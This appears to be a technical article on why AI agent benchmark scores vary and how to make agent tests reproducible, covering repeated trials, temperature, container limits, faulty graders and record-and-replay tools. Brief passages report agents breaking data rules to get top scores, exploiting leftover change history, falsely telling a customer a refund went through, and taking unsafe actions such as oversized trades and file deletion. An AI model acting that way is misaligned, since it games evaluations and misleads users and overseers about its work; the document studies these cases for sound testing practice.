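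The team tested three downloadable models in two agent harnesses, running each combination at the temperature the model's makers recommend and at zero, for 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

Most published scores come from a single run through the tasks. In this study, the gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

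The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores in ten runs, so it somewhat overstates the difference between two typical runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by about 1.7 points on average. Even so, a release gate that compares one old run with one new run and blocks any drop of 2 points or more will block an unchanged agent about one time in six.

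Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation between runs. In all six pairings of model and harness, the standard deviation at zero was at least as high as at the recommended temperature. For Qwen3-32B in one harness, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be chance, but a large reduction would have shown up in at least one pairing.

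It did delay the first difference between trajectories. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. The first difference still always came within the first 1% of the trajectory. Bjarnason and colleagues expect more variation on longer tasks, since differences have more time to build up. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing tasks of different lengths.

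Repeated trials also show how many tasks an agent solves only sometimes. The table gives pass@5 (at least one success in five trials) and pass^5 (five successes in five) for two configurations at their recommended temperatures:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview solved more than half of the tasks at least once in five attempts but fewer than a sixth of them every time. The stronger agent was steadier, though it also had a gap of 27 points between the two measures. The biggest gain from retrying came at temperature zero, where Devstral-2 in the other harness improved by 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5. (The paper's introduction and conclusion give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but DeepSWE-preview's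 gap in the table is 37.4.)

All three models are much less capable than the best current models. The difference between the two rows suggests that more capable agents may vary less on these tasks, but they will probably still vary on tasks that are hard for them.

### Fifty-two identical runs

A benchmark score averages over hundreds of tasks, while a company may care about a single job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated one job many times. The agent had to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw.

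One experiment paired three agent harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under the same settings. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095. The typical standard deviation within a single pairing was 0.0107, so choosing a different pairing made less difference than running the same one again. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of that variation came from the agents' work.

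Comparisons based on a few runs were unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Over 52 runs per pairing, a larger model was clearly better than a smaller one from the same family, with a gain of 0.0091, but the smaller model still came out ahead in 28% of single-run comparisons.

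Picking the highest-scoring run also risked picking one that had broken the task's rules about data. Ten of the 312 runs did so, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs in the study.

These figures come from one task and three harnesses that had all done well in an earlier round. Agents that differ more would be easier to tell apart. Every run that obeyed the rules improved on the original program, so a single run was enough to tell whether an agent could improve it. The models were hosted, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka couldn't hold the suppliers' systems constant. Changes to those systems may explain some of the variation, but a company using the same services would face them too.

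### The case against testing at temperature zero

Many teams set the temperature to zero in tests to get repeatable results, but the Feynman answers show that this may not work. A more serious problem is that the agent they test may behave differently from the one they release.

In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. In the other harness the gap was larger, with 34.4% solved at 1 and 19.2% at zero. A team that tested at zero and released at 1 would have underestimated its agent. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference, solving 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, perhaps partly because the two temperatures are so close. A team can't know which case applies to its agent without testing both settings.

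Testing at temperature zero can also make an agent look safer than it is. In the refund example, the agent denies the request 1.9% of the time at temperature 1, so it would wrongly deny about 19 of every 1,000 customers entitled to a refund. At temperature zero, it looks up the order every time, so the denials will never appear in testing, no matter how many trials are run.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means the output is identical every time. Distributional reproducibility means outputs vary but keep occurring at the same rates. Semantic stability means the meaning or result stays the same even if the wording changes. The paper argues that developers should aim for the second and third, because a single fixed output per prompt hides rare failures and abilities that appear only in some attempts.

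The paper's argument is mostly right for a release gate, since a team needs to know how often its agent will fail. But the subtitle's claim that deterministic inference "kills" goes too far. The harm comes from using only the top-scoring tokens, which exact repetition doesn't require. LMSYS added seeds to SGLang's deterministic mode so that it can repeat random choices at any temperature. A team could run each task with 20 different seeds at the temperature it will use for customers, and later reproduce any of the 20 trajectories exactly, provided the tools also return the same results.

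Those 20 runs are still a sample. A wrongful denial that happens in 1.9% of runs would appear at least once in only about a third of 20-run tests.

Temperature zero is still useful for finding the cause of a fault. Hydari and Iqbal recommend it, along with fixed seeds, for checking whether a change in behaviour came from the prompt, the tool definitions or the surrounding code. But on a shared server, comparing one run before a change with one after isn't enough to identify the cause, because the two runs could have differed without the change.

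## How do the environment and the test itself change the score?

Even a model that produced the same text every time could get different scores on the same test. A coding agent installs packages, compiles programs and downloads files, so its results depend on how much memory the test computer has, how fast the network is and whether a website has changed since the last run. The test can also be wrong, because its grader may reject a correct answer or require something the task never mentioned.

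### The same test with more memory

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents do technical jobs by typing commands, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from source code. Each trial runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and share of the computer's processors and memory. Version 2.0 recommends how much processing power and memory to allow for each of its 89 tasks.

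When Anthropic's engineers ran this version on their own machines, their scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, traces the mismatch to how strictly the two systems enforced the same recommended resource amounts. Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation in advance and shuts a container down if it exceeds a separate kill limit. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory could end a trial. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

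The engineers then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit, using the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks each time.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | Up to 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

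Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points but the success rate barely changed, because most trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, errors fell by only 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes would explain less than half of that gain even if every one had become a success. The rest came from agents using the extra resources for approaches they couldn't otherwise have tried, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

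One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects which approach scores better.

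The effect had the same direction on other Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the SWE-bench score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each.

Anthropic advises benchmark designers to specify both a guaranteed resource allocation and a kill limit for each task. The kill limit should be high enough to absorb brief spikes, but low enough that scores at the allocation and at the limit differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of 3x met both conditions. Anthropic doesn't give a minimum number of trials, but the rule needs one, because with only a few trials almost any two settings will score within noise of each other.

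### Time limits

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed trials on a later version of Terminal-Bench timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. Most of the gap disappeared when the time limit was 32 times as long. With GPT-5.4 mini, the same change shrank the gap from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed, which matters much more when users are waiting than when the agent runs overnight.

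A time limit also makes the score depend on things outside the agent. If the model provider responds slowly, the agent has less time to work. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that parallel trials share the network, so each one takes longer to download the packages that nearly every task needs. Removing the memory and time limits in that study raised success rates by about 5 to 10 points, mostly on a handful of tasks. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the load on the provider's servers varies too, but they haven't measured this.

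### Changing websites and leftover files

A solution to the `download-youtube` task in Terminal-Bench 1.0 might work one day and fail the next, because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots (Terminal-Bench, 2025).

Less obvious changes can break a task too. Version 2.0 used containers whose contents were all set in advance, but agents still had internet access, and some tasks relied on packages or web pages that later changed. An easy way to detect this is to regularly run a reference solution, a known correct answer to the task. If it used to pass and now fails, something other than the agent has changed.

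Trials can also affect each other. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tests because it looked through the project's change history, which still contained work from previous trials. Leftover data can also lower a score. In the shop, if the first trial refunds order 1182 and nobody resets the database, the next agent will see that the customer already has the money. It will rightly refuse to pay again, and a grader that looks for a new refund will fail it.

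*Scientific Agents* (2026) reports that the cloud service sometimes reused a container and cleared only the working directory, so installed packages and temporary files could carry over into a later trial and reduce its setup time. Nobody can now measure the effect because the researchers didn't log which trials shared a container. *SkillsBench* (2026) avoids the problem by deleting every container after one trial.

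### The simulated customer

The simulated customer in τ-bench and similar benchmarks is a language model, so its behavior also varies from trial to trial. It may leave out a preference or end the conversation too early, as it did when GPT-5 was about to book the $186 flight.

Suppose a simulated customer wants a refund to a gift card and mentions this in 80% of trials. The agent succeeds 95% of the time when the customer mentions it and 45% of the time otherwise. Its pass rate is:

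0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85

The testers then switch the customer to a newer model, which mentions the gift card only half the time:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70

The pass rate has dropped by 15 points, although the agent has not changed. A gate that compared the two pass rates would block a good release.

τ-bench's pass^k figures combine the customer's variation with the agent's, so they don't show how much comes from each. A team could get some idea by saving several opening messages and running the agent many times from each one. Saving the customer's whole side of the conversation works less well, because the script stops making sense as soon as the agent asks an unexpected question. At a minimum, the team should pin the customer's model and instructions as carefully as the agent's.

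### Twenty-eight faulty tasks

Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the help of AI agents, which collected user complaints, transcripts and task files, flagged suspect tasks and proposed repairs. Human maintainers decided which repairs to accept. People had already reviewed every task before release, and had looked for ways to cheat. The audit still found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one:

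| Defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Instructions and grader disagreed | 16 |
| Packages, websites or other outside material had changed | 12 |
| Too few resources, or another fault in the environment | 8 |

(The benchmark's own release note, Terminal-Bench (2026), counts nine tasks in the second group, so the boundaries are somewhat loose.)

The repaired version, 2.1, came out in May 2026, and Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on both. Pass rates on some tasks changed enormously:

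| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `polyglot-rust-c` | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| `torch-tensor-parallelism` | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| `overfull-hbox` | 53.3% | 36.7% |

On the first five, the old grader had often rejected agents' valid solutions. On the last, a broken setup had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects.

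The average pass rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, adding roughly 4 points to the average score on the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, about 12 points, and moved up three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents fell further behind, partly because most of the repaired tasks were hard and they rarely solved them anyway.

The overall ranking hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order). That is reassuring for broad comparisons, but the 19 agents range from weak to very strong and would keep roughly the same order under many changes to the test. The correlation is therefore of little help to a team choosing between two agents with similar scores.

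A task whose instructions and grader disagree can be repaired by changing either one. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had already published corrections to 11 of the tasks. Where the two disagreed, it rewrote the instructions to state what the grader checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the grader to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the grader expects can give away part of the answer. Changing the grader seems the better default, unless users care about the requirement it enforces.

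The AI auditors weren't reliable enough to work alone. Only 57.1% of the tasks they flagged were among the 28 in the final release, and they missed 28.6% of those 28. They did better on a sample of 34 tasks from other benchmarks, where 12 of their 14 flags were correct, but they missed a wrong reference answer and a grader that gave inconsistent results.

### Wrong answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used the other 26, and also ran their agents on all 50 for comparison. Accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the expected answer is wrong.

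Consistency didn't reliably improve, which makes sense, because a wrong key can make an agent fail every time, and that also counts as consistent.

Anthropic reports an even larger correction on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. One grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive agent harness, the same model scored 95%. The two scores don't show how much of the 53-point gain came from each change.

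Faults like these don't affect all models equally. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had several tasks that told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to *exceed* that score. Claude models followed the instructions and lost marks, while models that ignored the stated target did better.

Errors can also raise scores. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of benchmark material into models' training data as the reasons the company dropped a benchmark it had helped create. Such leakage can let a model pass from memory.

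### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 4.1

The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to reset the resources for version 4.0, released in 2026. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reaches it, and used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

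The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight:

- two that all the latest models solved five times out of five
- two that models refused to do
- two with publicly available solutions
- two with unresolved faults in quality or compatibility

Tasks that every model passes are useless for ranking models, but a company should keep them in its regression suite.

Benchmark version numbers now show how each update affects old results. In version x.y.z, a change in x means that the agent's environment or the set of tasks has changed, so testers must run the trials again. A change in y means that only the grading has changed, so they can regrade the agent's saved output. If only z changes, the old scores still stand. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* says that regrading works when the agent and the grader run in separate containers and the testers have saved the agent's output.

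The same article recommends some low-effort checks before a task goes live. The reference solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing and an agent told to cheat must both fail.

Version 4.1 followed in November. According to Snorkel AI, which contributes tasks, it keeps the 66 tasks but fixes graders and makes cheating harder. Under the numbering scheme, a team moving from 4.0 should be able to regrade its results without rerunning the agents.

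### Noise and bias

Some of these faults make a score vary at random, and others push it in one direction:

measured pass rate = true pass rate + bias + noise

Repeating trials reduces noise but not bias. If each of n independent trials passes with probability p, the measured pass rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), so four times as many trials cut it in half. Running `polyglot-c-py` 10,000 times on version 2.0 would only have given a more precise estimate of the agents' pass rate, which was about 5%.

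Many faults in the environment affect a whole batch of trials at once. If the supplier's servers are slow on Tuesday afternoon, every trial that afternoon loses time, and adding more trials won't reveal the problem. Suppose a team tests on B days with n trials a day, and the underlying pass rate varies between days with a standard deviation of s. The variance of the overall average is then:

s² ÷ B + p(1 − p) ÷ (B × n)

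If the true pass rate is 70% and the day-to-day standard deviation, s, is 2 points, running 4,000 trials on one day gives a score with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Spreading those trials over four days reduces it to 1.2 points. For this reason, Anthropic suggests running public coding benchmarks at several times and on several days.

Random crashes add noise to the score because which trials they hit varies by chance. They also bias the average downward, however many trials the team runs, because a crash can turn a success into a failure but hardly ever the reverse.

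| Source | Do more trials help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer's wording | Yes | More trials |
| Slow network or supplier | Only at other times | Spread trials over several days |
| Random crashes | They steady the average, but it stays too low | Raise the kill limit |
| Wrong answer key | No | Correct it and regrade |
| Files left by earlier trials | No | Use a new container each time |
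| New model playing the customer | No | Keep the old one, or retest both versions of the agent |

A release gate usually compares a new version with an old one. A bias that affects both equally cancels out, but often it affects one more than the other. For example, Claude Code crashed in Terminal-Bench 2.0's containers because they lacked a small system utility. After Z.ai installed the utility and made other fixes to the environment, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. A company that switched to Claude Code before those fixes could have seen a lower score because of the missing utility and wrongly concluded that the new agent was worse.

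A bias that cancels out when comparing two versions of an agent can still hide a regression. If a grader rejects correct answers, the task fails before and after an update, even if the update makes the agent stop giving correct answers. Anthropic advises suspecting the task first when a strong model fails it in all of many trials.

### Which trials count?

Testers must also decide how to treat trials that end abnormally. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by a failure at the model provider, but scores runs where the agent ran out of memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) reruns trials interrupted by infrastructure errors, and applies the same rule to every system it compares.

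It is sometimes hard to tell whether the agent or the test setup caused a failure. In Anthropic's experiment, the agent's own commands caused the memory spikes, but the testers had set a memory limit that left no room for them.

Timeouts matter most because they are so common. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 trials, gives a wrong answer in 20 and runs out of time in 20. Its pass rate is 60% if timeouts count as failures and 75% if the testers drop them. *SkillsBench* uses a timed-out trial only when no trial with a normal result can replace it, which will tend to favour slow agents. Buchanan and colleagues grade whatever the agent had finished when time ran out, and 11.8% of these timed-out trials pass.

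When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why trials failed, they excluded about 27% of the trials because of infrastructure errors other than agent timeouts. If testers don't report how many trials they excluded, and why, readers can't tell whether the rest are a fair sample.

### What a test record must pin

To repeat a result, another team needs more than the name of the model and the benchmark. It needs:

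- the exact model version, temperature, reasoning effort and service tier
- the version of the agent harness, with its instructions and tool definitions
- the version of every task, including its starting data, grader and reference solution
- the model and instructions behind any LLM judge or simulated customer
- the container image, the package versions and the rules for internet access
- the processors, storage, guaranteed memory and kill limit, and the software that enforces them
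- the time limits and the number of trials running at once
- what the testers reset between trials, and which container each trial used
- the number of trials, their dates and times, and the rule for excluding or rerunning them

Published records usually cover only part of the test setup. *MemDev-Bench* lists Claude Code 2.1.170, the model and its reasoning effort, the testing software version, one processor, 4 GB of memory, 10 GB of storage and a 3,000-second limit for the agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) adds the processor type, the container software, the dates of the experiments and a maximum of four agents per server on Terminal-Bench. It also reports that those agents used a faster service tier, which could affect any score that depends on a time limit.

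The team doesn't control some of these items and can only record them. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* acknowledges that fixing the settings doesn't control how quickly a remote model responds at any given moment. A hosted model's output also still varies, and a live website will keep changing unless the team replaces it with a recording.

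## How can an agent's run be reproduced offline?

Pinning every version and setting lets another team set up the same test, but the agent may still take different steps. To repeat a run without calling live services, testers have to replace parts of the system with stand-ins or recordings. Replacing more parts makes the test more repeatable but reduces the kinds of change it can detect.

| Technique | What actually runs | Changes it can test | Changes it can't test |
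|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One tool or parser | That piece of code | Prompt, model, how the pieces work together |
| Stubbed model | Harness and tools | Harness and tool code | Prompt, model |
| Full replay | Harness | Harness code | Tools, prompt, model |
| Partial replay | Harness and chosen steps | Code, prompt or model at those steps | Anything that comes from the recording |
| Live model in a simulated environment | Model, harness and simulated tools | Prompt, model, harness | The real services |

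### Unit tests of tools and parsers

A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself. For the shop's `issue_refund` tool, one test might request $60 on order 1182 and check that a refund appears in a test database. Another might request $66 and check that the tool returns an error and creates no refund. The harness also contains a parser, the code that reads tool calls in the model's output. Unit tests can give the parser bad output, such as an amount written as "sixty" or a missing order number.

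*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar tests for an agent's other parts. One checks whether a user can read someone else's stored memory, and another sends empty and very long queries to the agent's document search.

These tests don't need a model, so they are repeatable and cost little to run. But they would have passed even when the agent promised a refund that was never issued, because the refund tool correctly rejected the $66 refund.

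### A scripted model with real code

A test that runs the parser, harness and tools together needs a source of tool calls. LangChain's *Unit testing* describes a fake chat model that returns a prewritten response each time it is called. Programmers often use "stub", "mock" and "fake" interchangeably for a stand-in like this.

A test of how the shop's harness handles errors could work like this:

1. The tester scripts two responses, a call to `issue_refund` for $66 and a closing message.
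2. The harness sends its first request and gets the tool call.
3. The harness runs the real tool on a test database, and the tool returns an error.
4. The harness sends its second request, and the test checks that it contains the error.

The last step is possible because LangChain's fake model saves every message it receives. If the harness drops tool errors, this test fails every time. With a real model, the tester would have to wait for the model to happen to request the wrong amount.

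The tester wrote both of the model's responses, so the test can't show whether the real model would request $66 or what it would do after the error. Rewording the agent's instructions doesn't change those responses.

Kohl and colleagues, from BMW and Amazon Web Services, combine stubbed models, recorded trajectories and coded assertions. They call this structural testing. They recommend many quick tests of single components, fewer tests of how components interact, and fewer still of the whole agent. The slower tests run only if the quicker ones pass.

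One of their tests covers an agent that helps drivers. Scripted responses take the conversation through a diagnosis of the car, and then the real model takes over and has to book an appointment for winter tires. The test checks the trajectory for certain tool calls. One is `get_vehicle_status`, which came from the script, so finding it shows only that the harness and the tool worked. Another is `book_appointment`, which came from the real model, so that assertion does test the model. However, the assertion specifies the reason as "install winter tires", which a live model could easily phrase another way, so the test will be flaky unless the comparison allows for different wording.

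The team also does the reverse with an agent that investigates failures in cloud systems, scripting the tools' results while the model runs live. Testers can then invent a fault, such as a changed firewall rule, and see whether the agent finds it, so they don't have to break a real system.

Kohl and colleagues report that their developers diagnose failures faster with these tests, but haven't compared development with and without them. The tests ran 96% of the driver agent's code, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they covered.

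### When stubs drift from the real code

A stub is useful only while it behaves like the thing it replaces. Suppose the shop changes `issue_refund` to take amounts in cents instead of dollars. A harness test with the old stub will still pass when the harness sends 60 to refund $60, but a real customer would get 60 cents.

Stubs may be becoming more common because AI agents now write many tests. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million code changes made in 2025 across 2,168 projects. Among changes that touched tests, 36% of those by coding agents added stand-ins, compared with 26% of the others. The difference was smaller when agents were compared with other contributors to the same project. In projects with at least 50 changes by agents, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for other contributors. In projects with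 10 to 49, they were 27% and 24%.

Hora and Robbes warn that tests that use stand-ins may be easier to generate but worse at checking real interactions. They counted stand-ins by searching the code for names such as "mock" and "stub", and didn't measure whether the tests missed more faults. It's still sensible for a team whose coding agent writes its tests to check what those tests replace.

### Recording the refund

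Recording a real run avoids having to write the responses by hand. The recorder saves each request to the model or a tool, together with the response. Google's ADK, for example, stores these pairs in the order in which they happened. The failed headphones refund would produce nine of them:

| Call | Request | Stored response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 1st | Instructions, tool descriptions, customer's message | Call `verify_identity` |
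| `verify_identity` | Email and postcode | Match |
| Model, 2nd | Everything so far | Call `get_order` |
| `get_order` | Order 1182 | Headphones $60, shipping $6 |
| Model, 3rd | Everything so far | Call `get_refund_policy` |
| `get_refund_policy` | No inputs | Shipping not refundable |
| Model, 4th | Everything so far | Call `issue_refund` for $66 |
| `issue_refund` | Order 1182, $66 | Error: above the refundable $60 |
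| Model, 5th | Everything so far | "The refund has gone through" |

The recorder should also save the model version and settings. It should remove passwords and personal data before it writes the file, and LangChain's *Integration testing* shows how to filter these out. If the recorder replaces a customer's email address with a placeholder, the replay software has to do the same to each new request before comparing it with the recorded one.

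In full replay, the harness runs again, but every response comes from the file. The replay software intercepts the harness's first request and returns the stored call to `verify_identity`. When the harness tries to run that tool, the software returns "match" without accessing the shop's database. This continues until the closing message. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* says a replay takes milliseconds and makes no calls to the model's supplier.

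Full replay is good for testing code that handles bad model output. For example, the shop might add a check to its harness that holds back any message claiming a refund if `issue_refund` returned an error. The recording contains such a false claim, so every replay tests the check. A live model may well not make the claim in the next trial, which would leave the check untested.

### Matching a request to a recording

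Replay software needs a rule for choosing which stored response to return. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that matches calls by name and count, so the second call to the model gets the model's second recorded response. Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for building on language models, identifies a recording by a hash, a short code computed from the request. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, which requires both the position and the content to match.

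Matching requests by content requires first normalizing values that change between runs. Docker's software does this for the random ID that OpenAI's service attaches to each tool call.

The choice of rule determines what happens when something changes:

| Change | Name and count (Chronicle) | Position and content (SymTrace) |
|---|---|---|
| The harness reads the order a second time | Stops, because there is no second recording | Stops, because this isn't the expected request |
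| The same calls come in a different order | Continues | Stops |
| Somebody rewords the agent's instructions | Continues with the old responses | Stops at the first model call |

Chronicle's rule is most likely to mislead in the last row. If the shop added "never refund shipping" to its instructions, the replayed agent would still request $66. A developer might conclude that the new instruction doesn't work, although no model has processed it. Matching by content at least makes the problem obvious, but the team then has to re-record after every prompt edit.

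A replay can also leave recordings unused, for instance if the new harness skips a call. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that fails the replay when this happens, or when it can't match a model or tool call to a recording. Its permissive mode continues after a mismatch, but sends some unsupported model calls to the real provider. The recorder also reports network connections during replay without blocking them, so a team that wants a strictly offline test would need to block them itself.

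Llama Stack has a mode that makes a new recording whenever it can't find one. This is convenient while writing tests, but a release gate shouldn't use it. A changed prompt would trigger a live call, and the new response would be saved without anyone checking that it was correct.

### A recording can't stand in for a new model

A recording contains the old model's answers to the old requests. If a team switches to a new model and replays the file in full, the new model never runs, so the test gives the same result regardless of how good that model is.

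The alternative is to run the new model live and take only the tool results from the recording. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for agents that investigate technical faults. A report then compares the new model's observations, inferences and final verdict with the old model's from the same investigation. Running 50 saved investigations this way would show how often the two models reach the same verdict.

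This tests how the new model interprets the evidence the old model collected, but not what evidence the new model would have collected itself. Matching the old verdict is good only if that verdict was right.

In the headphones example, suppose a better model also requests a $66 refund at first, then reads the error and requests the correct amount, $60. The recording has no result for a $60 refund because the old agent never tried one, so a strict replay stops with an error.

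Even an unchanged model often departs from its own recording. The agents in Yagubyan's experiment used an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences per task over ten trials, depending on the model. If each live request has a 90% chance of matching the recording, a run with four tool calls has a 66% chance of matching throughout, and a run with 20 has a 12% chance. Discarding the runs that don't match would bias the test toward runs in which the new agent behaves most like the old one.

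Deterministic inference only makes one model repeat its answer to an identical request, so it doesn't help when the model changes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls rerunning an agent on a hosted model "a new experiment, not a reproduction", and a change of model requires such an experiment. The most useful parts of the old recording to keep are the customer's request and the starting state of the database, which together can become a test task.

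### Chronicle's partial replay

A team can run some steps live and take the rest from the recording, which is a middle option between full replay and a new experiment. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. The developer marks each point where the agent calls a model or tool or chooses its next step, then lists the points that should run live with new code.

They tested Chronicle on six incidents. In each one, an agent called a model, then a tool, then the model again, and the tool did something unsafe. The fix was a guard in the tool:

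| Incident | What went wrong | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The order number determined the amount | Maximum refund |
| Invoice | Wrong currency | Currency check |
| Trade | A dollar amount became a number of shares | Maximum trade value |
| Email | Too many recipients | List of allowed recipients |
| Payout | Somebody substituted another account | Account check |
| Deletion | The agent removed a production file | Block on deletion |

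In the trade incident, a customer asked for a trade of about $1,000, and the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's recorded first response, which includes the request to sell 1,000 shares. It then runs the tool and the second model call live and checks that the guard blocks the sale.

Full replay of the incidents gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. When the tool and second model call ran live, the tests correctly failed the code without the guard and passed both the fix and a harmless edit for all six incidents. They also did not fail on 30 unrelated wording changes.

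Chawla and Koul compared this with tests that stubbed every step. Those tests failed all three versions of the code in every incident, because the stub returned the recorded unsafe result whether or not the tool had a guard.

They then made small deliberate faults in the guarded tools, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". Each faulty version is a mutant, and a test catches it if the verdict differs from the verdict on the correct code. There were 192 mutants:

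| Result with partial replay | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Caught | 51 |
| Impossible to catch with these recordings | 110 |
| Changed only details that the test ignored, such as a status label | 31 |

The 110 mutants were impossible to catch because they didn't change the result for the recorded input. Suppose the shop caps refunds at $200 and the recorded agent requested $1,182. A mutant that also blocks refunds of exactly $200 would still block the $1,182 request, so only a test with a $200 refund could catch it. Other mutants changed code that never ran on the recorded input. One incident provides only one input, so the team still has to write tests for values around the limit.

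The tests caught 62% of the 82 mutants that changed anything about the recorded case. None of the uncaught mutants let the recorded unsafe action through.

Tests that stubbed every step caught none of the 192, but this comparison isn't very informative because those tests never run the tool and so can't detect changes to it. A unit test that calls the trading tool with the recorded 1,000 shares would be a more demanding comparison. It would run the same guard on the same input, so it should catch the same faults in the guard. Partial replay ought to be more useful when a fix affects several later steps, but that can't be tested with these three-step agents.

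The evidence has other limits, most of which Chawla and Koul acknowledge:

- All six agents use simulated models that always give the same response, so the 20 identical replays are partly guaranteed by design.
- Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together. Six correct verdicts show that the method works as intended, but not how many faults it would find elsewhere.
- The incidents have no loops, retries or groups of agents.
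- Chronicle doesn't yet handle tool calls that run at the same time, and it can't reproduce an error that a replayed step raised.
- If a developer forgets to mark a call to a clock or a database, that call runs live and Chronicle doesn't notice.

Recording overhead, at least, seems to be no obstacle. Recording a call took about 23 microseconds, and when Chawla and Koul timed a small real model with recording on and off, they found no measurable difference.

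### Partial replay with a real model

Luan and colleagues tested the idea with a real model on a much harder problem. They collected 536 failed runs by multi-agent systems working on web tasks. SymTrace replayed each run up to the step where human annotators had located the failure, then let the agents continue live, three times per run.

The same failure occurred in 80.8% of these attempts, compared with 68.0% when the agents restarted from the beginning. It occurred in all three attempts for 52.4% of the runs, compared with 41.4%. An LLM judge decided whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its decisions confirmed five errors, all missed matches, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

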